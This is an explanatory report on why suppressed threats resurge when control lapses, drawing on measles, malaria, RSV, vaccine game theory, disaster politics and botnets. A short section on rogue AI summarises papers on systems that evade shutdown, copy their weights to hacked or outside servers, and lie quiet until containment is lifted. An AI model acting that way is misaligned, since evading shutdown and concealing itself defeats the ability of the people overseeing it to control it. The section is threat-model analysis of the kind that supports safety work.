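# Why suppressed threats return when control lapses, from measles and malaria to botnets and rogue AI

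## What it means to suppress a threat rather than eradicate it

Health services stopped vaccinating the public against smallpox once it had disappeared worldwide, but they must keep vaccinating against measles because the virus still circulates. The Americas have eliminated measles twice, but travellers bring it back from elsewhere, and it spreads wherever too few people are immune. On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which oversees measles elimination in the region, withdrew the measles-free status of Mexico, Bolivia and the United States, which had held it since 2000 (Associated Press, *Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico*, 2026).

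Measles in these countries was a suppressed threat. Suppression means keeping a threat at a low level through continuing effort, without removing its ability to return. A large, sustained rise after a period of suppression is a resurgence. The clearest terms and many of the best-documented cases come from infectious disease, but governments also suppress insect pests, and police forces and software companies suppress networks of hijacked computers. Some researchers now ask whether anyone could suppress AI systems that copy themselves.

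### Control, elimination and eradication

In March 1997 a scientific workshop at Dahlem in Germany tried to define "eradication" and related terms. Earlier writers had used "eradication" for anything from the extinction of a germ to a halt in its spread within one area. Dowdle (1998) set out the hierarchy of definitions that the workshop discussed in *The principles of disease elimination and eradication*. Khawar, Donovan and colleagues note in *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (2023) that the World Health Organization (WHO) has since built the definitions into its strategic recommendations.

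| Term | What deliberate effort has achieved | Where | Must the effort continue? | Example in Dowdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Less infection, illness or death, down to an acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of disease | No new cases of the disease | A defined area | Yes | Neonatal tetanus |
| Elimination of infection | No new infections with the germ | A defined area | Yes, to stop it re-establishing itself | Measles, polio |
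| Eradication | No new infections with the germ, permanently | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |

Suppression is control in this sense. Elimination goes further by ending sustained spread in one area, but the work must continue because the threat still exists elsewhere. Of the four, only eradication allows the work to stop.

A country that has eliminated a disease can still have cases. In the Americas, a country earns elimination status for measles by interrupting local transmission for at least 12 months, with surveillance good enough to detect any that continued. It loses the status when the virus spreads continuously for 12 months, as Michaud explains in *Measles Elimination Status* (2026). After 2000, US officials still recorded measles cases every year, usually fewer than 200, and traced most of them to international travel.

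The word "elimination" can mislead. Khawar and colleagues collected the official goals for 27 infectious conditions and found nine kinds of goal. By the 1997 definitions, six of the nine amounted to control, two to elimination and one to eradication. One of the six is "elimination as a public health problem", which WHO has set as a goal for leprosy and trachoma, among others. A country meets it by reducing the disease below a target level, and must then keep working to hold it there. *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals*, a study of neglected tropical diseases, attributes the loose usage to the need to keep politicians motivated. It also warns, citing leprosy, that if a programme eases off because it has reached "elimination", progress stalls at best, and at worst the disease rebounds. One conference working group, in a report that the US Centers for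 Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published, suggested dropping the word and speaking only of degrees of control leading, where feasible, to eradication.

Eradicating smallpox saved much of the effort of controlling it, but not all of it. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. *Post-eradication* (World Health Organization, 2016) lists the policies that followed. Vaccination ended for everyone except researchers at special risk, while WHO kept a vaccine reserve, supervised the laboratories that still held the virus and investigated rumours of new cases. Because of those laboratory stocks, smallpox counts as eradicated but not extinct. Dowdle uses "extinction" only for a germ that no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory, and gives no example.

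Smallpox was also an unusually good target. The vaccine gave lifelong immunity, no animal harboured the virus, and the symptoms made cases easy to find, according to *Use of 'eradication' in HIV cure-related research*. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, a history of the campaign, warns against treating it as a template for other diseases. Campaigns to eradicate malaria, hookworm and yellow fever all failed, and smallpox remains the only human disease ever eradicated. For nearly every other threat, the realistic choice is to suppress it or live with it.

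### Why a suppressed threat keeps its ability to return

A threat grows when its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case produces, is above one, and dwindles when it is below one. Epidemiologists distinguish R0, the value in a population with no immunity and no control, from R, the value under present conditions. Measles has a very high R0, about 12 to 18 according to Michaud. Vaccination pushes R below one because most of the people a patient meets are immune, but it does not change R0. If the immune share of the population falls, R climbs back towards its old value, and the virus can start spreading again without any new advantage.

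Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) describe malaria in the same terms in *Malaria resurgence*. Spraying and treatment can hold the disease far below its natural level, which depends on the local mosquitoes, the ecology and the way people live, but malaria returns to that level without active suppression. They allow that a country can eventually stop active measures without eradication if economic development or environmental change slowly lowers R0 itself far enough. Ordinary control programmes, however, usually leave the natural level unchanged.

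A threat also needs a reservoir, a place or group in which it persists and from which it can spread again, such as an animal species or a community where few children are vaccinated. Reservoirs are central to Dowdle's account of which diseases can be eradicated. He names three main indicators: an intervention that interrupts transmission, a practical test that detects infections capable of spreading, and a germ that needs humans to complete its life cycle, has no other vertebrate host and does not multiply in the environment. He does not consider an independent reservoir an absolute barrier if the available tools can reach it.

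Often the reservoir lies beyond the border, and the threat returns by importation. *How absolute is zero?* quotes the report of a 1982 conference, which described elimination as "reversible by importation of infection from other areas". When the Americas lost their measles-free status as a region, PAHO (2025) said the risk of reintroduction will last until measles is gone worldwide.

An imported measles case need not spread far. Between 2001 and 2011, about 40 per cent of measles cases in the United States came from abroad, and the 64 outbreaks of those years had a median size of six cases. By Michaud's figures, the imported share was only 10 per cent in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026 up to mid-November, because far more of the spread was local. Border checks and travel advice could have affected how many cases arrived, but how far each one spread depended on immunity inside the country.

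### A standing cost with an invisible return

The smallpox campaign cost donors and the affected countries about 23 million dollars a year between 1967 and 1979, according to the Center for Global Development, an American research institute. The United States now saves the equivalent of all its contributions every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate against the disease or treat it. When a disease is only suppressed, the spending has to continue. Each new generation of children needs measles vaccine, however long ago the last large outbreak was.

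The benefit of those payments is hard to see because officials can count the cases that occur but not the cases prevented. As a programme becomes more effective, the visible case for it weakens. PAHO estimates that measles vaccine has prevented more than six million deaths in the Americas over 25 years, but nobody can identify the people it saved. A finance ministry looking at the United States in an ordinary year after 2000 would have found a vaccination programme for every child in the country and fewer than 200 measles patients.

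Khawar and colleagues warn that if people believe a disease has gone when it has only declined, donors may withdraw money and the public may stop taking precautions, and the disease can then re-emerge. Surveillance can show that the germ is still circulating, and an outbreak in a neighbouring country can show people that the threat remains without harming them, but both require somebody to keep monitoring the disease.

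Still, eradication is not always the better choice. Dowdle notes that it costs more in the short term, is vulnerable to war, diverts money and staff from other health problems, and causes a serious loss of credibility if it fails. A government may reasonably prefer to pay for suppression indefinitely, but later governments will then have to continue it.

### Three things that "lapse" can mean

A suppressed threat can come back through three different histories, and a chart of rising cases looks much the same for each. People tend to conclude that somebody let it come back.

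Control efforts may weaken. In the highlands of western Kenya in the 1950s, three rounds of insecticide spraying with WHO support cut the share of people carrying malaria parasites to between 0.5 and 2 per cent. In 1957 the local government had to take over the cost. Spraying alone would have used the district's entire health budget, so the programme ended, and by 1959 malaria had risen markedly, according to Cohen and colleagues.

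A threat may grow stronger while the effort to control it stays the same. Mosquitoes can evolve resistance to an insecticide, and malaria parasites to a drug. People without immunity may move into a malarial district, or new irrigation may give mosquitoes more places to breed. Spraying the same number of houses then gives less protection than before.

A programme may also keep its staff and budget but do the work badly, so that sprayers miss houses or clinics fail to follow up patients. Cohen and colleagues put Mauritius in this category. After the island was certified as having eliminated malaria, its programme grew lax, and the disease returned following a natural disaster. The categories overlap here, because the laxness included ending regular testing and reducing mosquito control, which are also cuts in effort.

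Strictly speaking, a lapse is a fall in control effort, whether chosen, forced or unnoticed. This includes poor execution, even if the budget stays the same. A threat that outgrows a constant effort is not a lapse, and calling it one wrongly blames the defenders for reducing their effort. The remedies also differ. More money can restart a cancelled programme, but it will not make a failed insecticide work, and it may do little for a service whose managers have stopped checking results.

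Cohen and colleagues found 75 malaria resurgences between the 1930s and the 2000s. Published accounts blamed a weakened control programme, at least in part, for 68 of them, a rise in malaria's natural potential to spread for 44, and resistance to drugs or insecticides for 24, with some resurgences attributed to more than one cause. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes rested on any in-depth analysis; the rest were assertions. A writer who sees malaria rise after a budget cut will naturally blame the cut. Showing that a lapse in control was responsible requires records of both the control effort and the cases, and some reason to think that the threat itself had not changed in the meantime.

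### Botnets and rogue AI

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Malicious software on each machine contacts the criminals' servers for instructions, such as to send spam or install more malware. Police and companies respond with takedowns, which seize or disable those servers. A takedown can halt a botnet in a day, but the machines stay infected unless defenders also clean them, and the operators may still be free to build new servers. The infected machines and the operators can each act as a reservoir.

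A rogue AI is an AI system that runs outside anyone's control and can obtain computing power and start more copies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "rogue replication" when such a system evades shutdown and produces a self-sustaining population that outlives the system's original task. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) write that it could spread by running more agents on stolen access credentials, installing freely downloadable models on hacked computers, or copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to outside servers. The population grows only if it adds agents faster than it loses them to detection, shutdown and exhausted budgets. Their model is theoretical, and according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication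 in its evaluations up to 2025.

If a population of rogue AIs did establish itself, defenders could plausibly suppress it by raising its losses. Eradication looks much harder by Dowdle's indicators. A rogue AI might hide from any test that defenders devised, and idle copies of its weights would serve as a reservoir. Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems as members of the population, so they exclude a copy on an idle disk, even though it could start a new population years later. No organization could realistically supervise every disk that might hold a model, the way WHO could supervise the few laboratories that kept smallpox virus.

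If people could suppress a rogue AI but not eradicate it, the outcome would therefore depend partly on whether they kept suppressing it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers a drastic case in which containment lasts only as long as disabled infrastructure stays switched off. The AI would probably keep quiet, and people would be strongly tempted to switch everything back on. The paper considers it unlikely that anyone would leave the infrastructure off unless the damage had already come close to threatening human existence.

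## Why a suppressed population grows back: thresholds and rebound

How soon a threat returns depends on what suppressed it. Vaccination leaves immune people who keep blocking an infection for years after a campaign stops. Masks and school closures cut transmission only while they are in place. An insect pest or a botnet may meet no immunity, so it can start growing again as soon as control stops.

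### The herd-immunity threshold

Suppose a share p of the population is immune and people mix at random. A patient who would infect R0 others in a population without immunity now infects only R0 × (1 − p), because the other contacts are immune. The infection dwindles if that number is below one, which happens when p is greater than 1 − 1/R0. This value is called the herd-immunity threshold.

Measles has an R0 of 12 to 18, which gives a threshold of 92 to 94 per cent. Vaccination coverage must be higher than this because the vaccine does not protect everyone. According to Michaud, two doses are 97 per cent effective at preventing infection. Dividing the threshold by 0.97 gives a required coverage of about 94.5 to 97.4 per cent, so the usual target of 95 per cent is near the bottom of the range. The table shows the results if vaccination is the only source of immunity.

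| R0 | Immune share needed | Two-dose coverage needed | R at 95% coverage | R at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 0.94 | 1.52 |
| 18 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 1.41 | 2.29 |

When nearly everyone is immune, a small fall in coverage has a large effect. A drop from 95 to 90 per cent raises the susceptible share from about 8 to about 13 per cent, and R rises in proportion, by more than half.

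The range of 12 to 18 is less certain than its frequent use suggests. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* fitted a transmission model to 172 antibody surveys from 57 countries and obtained values from 0.93 to 147. Fewer than 13 per cent of the surveys gave a median between 12 and 18. The estimates varied less among surveys that included adults. *Guarding the gatekeepers*, a review of measles in hospitals, found published values from 1.4 to 770 and no standard way of estimating them. Crowding and other local conditions explain some of the variation, but the most extreme values probably result more from the surveys and methods.

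The threshold applies locally because people do not mix at random. If unvaccinated families live near one another and send their children to the same schools, measles can spread among them even when the country's overall coverage looks sufficient.

### The honeymoon period

An outbreak may not follow soon after vaccination declines, because people who are already immune remain so and the susceptible share grows only as unvaccinated children are born. A rough calculation, not taken from any study, illustrates the delay. In a population where 5 per cent are susceptible, R0 is 12 and births replace one-sixtieth of the population each year, measles can spread once the susceptible share passes one-twelfth, or 8.3 per cent. Reaching that threshold takes about two years if vaccination stops altogether and about 13 years if coverage falls to 80 per cent.

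During those years an imported case would cause at most a small outbreak, so anyone watching only the case count would conclude that the lower coverage was doing no harm. Even after R passes one, no outbreak starts until somebody brings in the virus, and the longer that takes, the more susceptible children it can infect.

A similar delay can occur even when nobody has reduced the control effort. *Measles in developing countries. Part II. The predicted impact of mass vaccination* (McLean and Anderson, 1988) models a community with a high birth rate, using antibody data from Dakar in 1957, when children there caught measles at an average age of about 13 months. The model tracks people by age through five states: protected by their mother's antibodies, susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, and immune. McLean and Anderson then simulated programmes that vaccinated 50, 75 or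 80 per cent of susceptible nine-month-olds and kept coverage constant.

After vaccination began, measles fell to a very low level for some years and then returned in recurrent epidemics, spaced further apart than before. McLean and Anderson named the quiet phase the "honeymoon period". Before vaccination, repeated epidemics had kept the number of susceptible people close to the level at which the virus can just sustain itself. Vaccination pushed the number below that level. But none of the programmes reached enough children to stop transmission for good, so the number slowly rose again, and it rose more slowly when coverage was higher.

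They warned health planners that a major epidemic after early success is "not necessarily a sign of a decline in vaccine uptake". A disease can therefore resurge even when nobody has cut the vaccination programme, if the programme was never strong enough to stop transmission.

Baker, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in models of common infections where people keep up masks and other measures indefinitely. Cases fall sharply at first, but epidemics return as susceptible people accumulate.

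### When temporary control ends in more cases

Spraying against mosquitoes, isolating patients and closing schools all prevent infections, and so also prevent the immunity those infections would have left. In *After the honeymoon, the divorce*, Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd (2020) found that when such measures stop, total infections since control began can come to exceed the number that would have occurred without control. They call this the "divorce effect".

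Their simplest model divides one million people into susceptible, infectious and recovered groups. The infection kills nobody, lasts five days on average and leaves lifelong immunity. People live for 60 years on average, and births match deaths. The disease is already endemic when control begins. Control starts at full strength, cuts transmission by a fixed share and ends abruptly. Contact with other populations, equivalent to two extra infectious people, keeps reintroducing the infection.

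In the main example, R0 is 5 and control halves transmission for one year. An endemic disease has an R of about one, so halving transmission lowers R to about 0.5 and the infection almost disappears. Cases stay rare for about six months after control ends, and then a large outbreak begins. At the worst point, the cumulative number of cases is about 40 per cent higher than it would have been without control, and it stays higher for about two years.

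The outbreak infects more people than the control had spared because an epidemic overshoots. When the susceptible share has fallen back to the level at which R equals one, many people are still infectious and go on infecting others. This pushes the susceptible share below its usual endemic level, so an unusually quiet period follows. Over the long run, cumulative infections with and without the control converge.

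Hollingsworth and colleagues then assumed a control that stops all transmission, and varied R0 and the length of control. The effect always appeared when R0 was below 20 and control lasted less than 20 years, with a peak excess of 20 to 60 per cent. Avoiding it required decades of control. In a version with mosquitoes and mild seasonality, a year of insecticide that halved the insects' lifespan prevented seasonal outbreaks for two years. An outbreak in the third year peaked at about eight times the usual level, and the cumulative excess reached about 50 per cent.

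When transmission is seasonal, the size of the rebound depends on when control ends. In a simulation with an R0 of 10, one year of control led to a peak excess of about 40 per cent if it ended on day 700, and about 70 per cent if it ended on day 515. The best time to stop was shortly after the seasonal peak in transmission.

The researchers tested three schedules for twelve one-month treatments to see whether timing could prevent the rebound. Treating once a year, at the height of the season, still ended in a large outbreak after the last treatment. Treating whenever 200 people per million were infectious used up all twelve treatments within four years and led to a worse outbreak. When a computer chose the dates to minimize the later excess of infections, it nearly eliminated that excess for a directly transmitted infection, but only by scheduling most treatments after outbreaks had peaked,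 when they did little good.

This is a serious but limited argument against short programmes. The size of the excess depends on when one stops counting infections, and postponing infections can be worthwhile in itself, most obviously if a vaccine arrives before control ends. When Hollingsworth and colleagues modelled controls that confer immunity, such as vaccines, the divorce effect did not appear, even if protection was fairly short. They recommend treating controls that do not confer immunity as stopgaps, planning the exit in advance, and monitoring how many people are susceptible as well as how many are ill. They do not recommend stopping existing programmes.

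Their evidence comes entirely from models. They acknowledge that the effect would be hard to see in real data, because researchers seldom add up cases over many years and because control often fails during wars or disasters, whose own effects on disease are hard to separate from those of losing control. They suggest that the COVID-19 restrictions might provide a natural experiment.

### The return of respiratory syncytial virus

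Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) infects the lungs and airways and is most dangerous to infants. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it caused an epidemic every winter in most of the United States, and in 2020 there was still no vaccine. Measures meant for COVID-19 also suppressed RSV, and governments later lifted them for reasons unrelated to RSV. This makes the case unusually close to an experiment on what happens when controls that don't make people immune are lifted.

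In June 2020, Baker, Park and colleagues forecast in *The impact of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions on the future dynamics* how COVID-19 restrictions would affect later outbreaks of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). They estimated from the falling share of positive laboratory tests that the restrictions had cut RSV transmission by at least 20 per cent. Using a model fitted to earlier US case records, they simulated a 20 per cent reduction lasting six months or a year in more than 300 US counties and Mexican states. In most places, susceptible people accumulated and large outbreaks followed, with a likely peak in the winter of 2021–22. The earliest simulated outbreak in Texas came in 2022, and outbreaks in Florida tended to come in summer. The researchers cautioned that they could not predict the course of the restrictions and had assumed the same reduction everywhere.

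Hamid, Winn and colleagues report in *Seasonality of Respiratory Syncytial Virus* that the United States had no RSV epidemic in the winter of 2020–21. The next epidemic began 21 weeks early, in May 2021, and peaked in July. It also peaked in July in the federal region that includes Texas, months before the earliest date in the forecast. In Florida it peaked in June, which the forecast had included as a possibility.

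The size of the rebound is harder to judge. At the July 2021 peak, 15 per cent of tests were positive, within the pre-pandemic range of 13 to 16 per cent, although the epidemic lasted 33 weeks instead of the usual 27. The November 2022 peak was higher, at 19 per cent. But by then the reporting laboratories were running about three times as many tests as in 2019–20, partly because they were testing for several viruses at once, so the percentages are hard to compare.

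British data suggest one reason for the error in timing. *Determinants of RSV epidemiology following suppression through pandemic contact restrictions* (Koltai, Krauer and colleagues, 2022) ran about 20,000 versions of an RSV model and kept the 6,098 that reproduced the normal British pattern. It assumed that restrictions cut transmission by 90 per cent until May 2021. The versions that also matched the early outbreak of 2021 had a weaker seasonal effect and a higher baseline rate of transmission. Before the pandemic, RSV may have kept to the winter partly because each winter's epidemic left too few susceptible children to sustain a summer one.

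The same model overestimated the rebound. It projected a 30 to 60 per cent rise in young children's hospital admissions in the first year if social contact returned to normal at once. The actual season was only marginally larger than earlier ones and was declining by January 2022. Koltai and colleagues offer two explanations. People still had fewer contacts than before the pandemic, and a child's risk may depend more on age than on earlier infections, in which case a toddler who missed a first infection would have been less vulnerable than the model assumed. *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24* reports that RSV activity in England was lower than expected in the winter after the summer surge, as it would be if the summer outbreak had overshot.

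The data support the basic mechanism well. RSV returned when restrictions eased, after a build-up of susceptible children, and at a time of year when it was normally scarce. But the data do not establish the divorce effect. That would require comparing total infections from 2020 onwards with a credible estimate of how many would have occurred without restrictions, and percentages of positive tests are not enough to make that comparison.

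A large susceptible population makes a rebound possible but does not guarantee one. *Prevalence of common respiratory viruses of infants with respiratory tract infections*, a review of European studies, found that RSV and rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold, rebounded quickly, while several other suppressed viruses, including parainfluenza, did not regain their earlier levels. The review suggests that the faster-spreading viruses may have crowded out the rest.

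### Threats that leave no immunity

An insect pest can start growing back as soon as control stops, without waiting for a new generation of susceptible hosts. So can a botnet, if the computers that defenders have cleaned are still vulnerable. Growth from the surviving remnant is exponential at first, so a remnant of size N becomes N × e^(gt) after t weeks, where g is the weekly growth rate. It slows only when the threat runs short of food, territory or machines.

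A suppressed population regains its old size in a time equal to ln(old size / remaining size) / g, where g is its growth rate. At a growth rate of 20 per cent a week, a population cut to one-hundredth of its former size recovers in about 23 weeks. Cutting it to one ten-thousandth leaves a remnant a hundred times smaller but delays recovery by only another 23 weeks.

Control of this kind does not deplete immunity, so the threat returns to its natural level without the overshoot that Hollingsworth and colleagues describe, and the harm prevented in the meantime is not offset later.

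How much lapse can defenders afford? The following answer is the report's own arithmetic, not a published result. Let the population shrink at a rate s while control is working and grow at a rate g while it is not, and let f be the share of time without control. Over a long period, growth adds g × f to the logarithm of the population's size and control subtracts s × (1 − f). The population declines only if g × f is smaller than s × (1 − f), which rearranges to:

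f < s / (s + g)

If control shrinks a population by 5 per cent a week and the population grows by 20 per cent a week when control lapses, each week of lapse takes four weeks of control to undo. The population therefore holds steady if control lapses for one week in five (0.05 / 0.25), and grows if it lapses for a larger share of the time. (These are continuous rates. Compounding the percentages weekly gives a limit of 22 per cent.) Doubling the rate of decline under control raises the limit to one week in three, and so does halving the rate of growth during lapses.

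The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that no new members arrive from outside, but either rate can change. Resistance to an insecticide lowers s. If the threat no longer grows without control, as in some places where malaria did not return, g is zero or negative and a lapse does no harm. A population whose members depend on one another may shrink on its own once it falls below a critical size.

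The formula also doesn't account for how the lapses are spaced. Suppose defenders miss all 20 of the weeks they are allowed to miss in 100. If they miss one week in every five, the population never rises more than about 22 per cent above its starting point. If they miss all 20 weeks in a row, it grows about 55-fold, and they then need 80 weeks of uninterrupted work to bring it back down. That assumes they can still remove 5 per cent of it a week, but a spraying team that can treat only a fixed number of houses will reach a much smaller share of an infestation 55 times as large.

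## Why control effort fades after it succeeds

When control succeeds, people lose some of their reasons to continue it. Parents see little danger in a disease that nobody around them catches, and politicians gain little from preventing an outbreak that voters never see. Economists, political scientists and doctors have each described part of this loss of motivation, but the quality of their evidence varies widely.

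### Demand for a vaccine falls with the disease

Geoffard and Philipson (1995) argued that people could never vaccinate a disease out of existence if they bought the vaccine only when it was worth the price to them. Their economics paper, *Disease Eradication*, appeared in a journal in 1997, and Philipson (1999) restates the argument in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*.

In the model, people decide whether to vaccinate newborn children. The key assumption is that, for any price above zero, nobody buys the vaccine when infection is below a certain level. If the disease were on its way to vanishing, infection would at some date drop below that level and stay there. From then on nobody would vaccinate, and each year's births would add to the susceptible share. Because R0 is above one, infection would eventually grow again, so the disease cannot vanish.

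The result holds whether one firm makes the vaccine or many do, and whether or not people foresee the course of the disease. Competition lowers the price, but not below cost. A monopolist has another reason to keep the price high, because eradication would destroy its market. According to Philipson, subsidies and compulsory vaccination help less than one might expect, because vaccinating one group makes the disease rarer and so gives everyone outside the scheme less reason to get vaccinated.

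In this argument, the infected share can keep shrinking forever without reaching zero. In a real town, the last patient may recover without infecting anyone while most people are still immune, and the disease is then gone until a traveller brings it back. The argument also doesn't cover campaigns that give vaccine away and seek out the unvaccinated, as the smallpox campaign did. It is better at explaining why demand falls than at predicting what the disease will do.

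Philipson's main evidence that people respond to the level of infection comes from HIV. The San Francisco Men's Health Study interviewed unmarried men every six months between 1983 and 1992. As the infected share rose, the proportion of uninfected men who caught the virus between interviews fell. If behaviour had not changed, that proportion should have risen, because each man was more likely to meet an infected partner. Philipson concedes that differences among the men could produce the same pattern, for instance if those who took the most risks caught the virus early. The evidence also comes from a period when infection was becoming more common, so it doesn't test the worry about suppression, which is that people grow careless as a disease recedes.

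People do not always resume vaccination when a disease returns. During the French measles outbreak of 2008–2011, news stories stressed the risk to young adults and infants, but *Measles Elimination Efforts and 2008–2011 Outbreak, France* reports that they failed to raise vaccination coverage, although coverage did improve over the outbreak as a whole. The health ministry held no mass catch-up campaign in schools, mainly because a scare over the hepatitis B vaccine had followed the school campaigns of the 1990s.

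### Vaccination as a game

*Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) models the same problem as a game in which each parent's best choice depends on what other parents do. Let π(p) be the chance that an unvaccinated child eventually catches the disease when a share p of children are vaccinated, and let r be the harm parents expect from the vaccine divided by the harm they expect from the infection. A self-interested parent vaccinates only if r is smaller than π(p), so coverage settles where the two are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. If r exceeds the chance of infection in an unvaccinated population, nobody vaccinates.

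When vaccine coverage is above the herd-immunity threshold, the infection cannot persist, so an unvaccinated child's risk of catching it, π(p), is zero. Any risk from the vaccine, however small, is then the greater one. A few parents can therefore reduce their children's risk by refusing the vaccine, and coverage falls back. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* points out that this should hold in principle even for a disease as deadly as smallpox.

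How far coverage slips depends on r. In the standard model with births and deaths, and with a vaccine that always works, the equilibrium is:

p* = 1 − 1 / (R0 × (1 − r))

For a disease with an R0 of 12, the low end of the usual range for measles, the formula gives these values.

| Expected harm of vaccine relative to infection (r) | Coverage if parents consider only their own child |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% |
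| 0.01 | 91.6% |
| 0.10 | 90.7% |
| 0.50 | 83.3% |
| 0.80 | 58.3% |
| 0.90 | 16.7% |
| 0.92 or more | 0% |

If parents judge the risks accurately, selfishness therefore reduces coverage very little. Measles is far more than a hundred times as dangerous as its vaccine, so coverage falls less than a tenth of a percentage point short of herd immunity, though even that lets the virus persist. Brettin, Rossi–Goldthorpe and colleagues (2018), in *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination*, likewise found that self-interested choices would leave Ebola vaccination negligibly short of herd immunity. Coverage collapses only when parents believe the vaccine is nearly as harmful as the disease, which may be easier to believe if they have never seen the disease.

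*Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* describes two vaccine scares in Britain. Press reports of alleged harm began in 1974 for the whooping cough vaccine and in 1998 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Each time, vaccination coverage in England and Wales fell and took many years to recover. Large outbreaks of whooping cough followed the first scare. Coverage fell much less in the second and the outbreaks were smaller, but measles was endemic again by 2008. The slow recoveries fit a prediction by Bauch and Earn that coverage is hard to restore after a scare even when parents' fear of the vaccine has greatly diminished. But both declines in coverage followed news reports, so the rarity of the diseases was at most a contributing cause.

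### Voters reward relief and ignore preparedness

Governments can make up for weak private demand by giving vaccines away or requiring them, but the effort then depends on public budgets. Some of the best evidence on how voters respond to such spending comes from storms and floods. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results across about 3,100 US counties from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending was mostly payments after a disaster, for example to farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood defences, training and earthquake planning.

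A study of US counties compared the vote share of the party holding the presidency with disaster relief and preparedness spending per person over the previous three years. It controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous result, lasting differences between counties and national swings. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

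Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by relating each county's disaster damage to its earlier preparedness spending. An extra 1 per cent of spending over two election cycles, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million, a saving of about $7.37 per dollar spent. Assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent depreciation a year, they put the total saving at about $15 per dollar. These are averages, and the best project the government had passed over would probably have saved less per dollar. The one-cycle estimate is also imprecise, since their standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly $1.60 to $13.

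Forgetfulness alone does not explain why voters ignored preparedness spending, because relief in the year before an election won no more votes than relief spread over three years. Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. They may therefore care less about whether money goes to prevention or cure than about getting a cheque, but only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to settle the question. Mosquito spraying would be at a disadvantage either way, since it prevents harm in advance and pays residents nothing.

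The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy briefing on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), challenges the idea that voters are indifferent to preparedness. It attributes low spending partly to legislators, who typically think the public cares more about relief. The two findings are compatible, because people can favour a policy without basing their votes on it.

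If so, publicity might help. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 per cent better in participating counties than in others, though they could not rule out other causes. The next administration cancelled the programme in 2001.

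### Attention moves on

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), Downs, an American economist, described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts know about a problem before the public does. Then a dramatic event causes alarm and confidence that society can solve it. Enthusiasm cools as people realize what a solution would cost, and interest declines. For a long time afterward, the problem gets only occasional attention, though it is usually still unsolved. Downs drew this pattern from his reading of American environmental politics and did not measure attention. Changes in US federal agencies do come in cycles, which tend to peak when public concern does or just after, but the timing varies by policy area.

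Losing interest in a suppressed threat is easier to defend because it follows a real improvement. Lee Reichman, an American tuberculosis specialist, called this pattern the "U-shaped curve of concern" in a 1991 editorial. Concern falls as cases fall and rises again only after the disease has returned. He was writing during a tuberculosis resurgence, when New York was suffering the effects of earlier health cuts. Because concern has no natural unit, the curve is better understood as a doctor's summary of events than as a measurement.

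People who finance pandemic preparedness speak of "panic and neglect", a phrase that an international working group hosted by the World Bank put in the title of a 2017 report. They mean that funding rises sharply during an outbreak and falls afterwards. Budget records make this claim easier to test than Reichman's, but a falling budget does not prove neglect, because some emergency spending should end with the emergency. A fair test would compare spending several years after an outbreak with spending before it and with the cost of the remaining work.

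Fading interest is better documented after hurricanes. Healy and Malhotra cite two polls taken in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters called flood protection the top concern. The polls asked different questions, so comparing them probably overstates the fall. Delays in building the levees are stronger evidence. The government expanded work on them after a hurricane in 1965 and expected to finish in 1978. It postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck.

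A new threat can also draw money away from an old one. US federal spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Total preparedness spending still doubled because of new grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, so the total alone would not have shown the cut.

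### Control never stops costing money

*Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) defines a disease as under control when public policy keeps its circulation below the level it would reach if people were left to protect themselves. If the government withdraws, the disease can rise to that level even though people still take their own precautions.

Barrett's case for eradication is that it can end the cost of vaccination as well as the illness. Suppose control costs $10 million a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Paying for ever is then equivalent to paying $250 million today, so a government could spend up to that amount on eradication and break even, without counting the benefit of preventing illness. A minister who considers only the next five years would count a saving of about $45 million and might well refuse. The same short view favours cutting a suppression programme, since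 the savings begin at once and a honeymoon period may delay the outbreaks until after the minister has left office.

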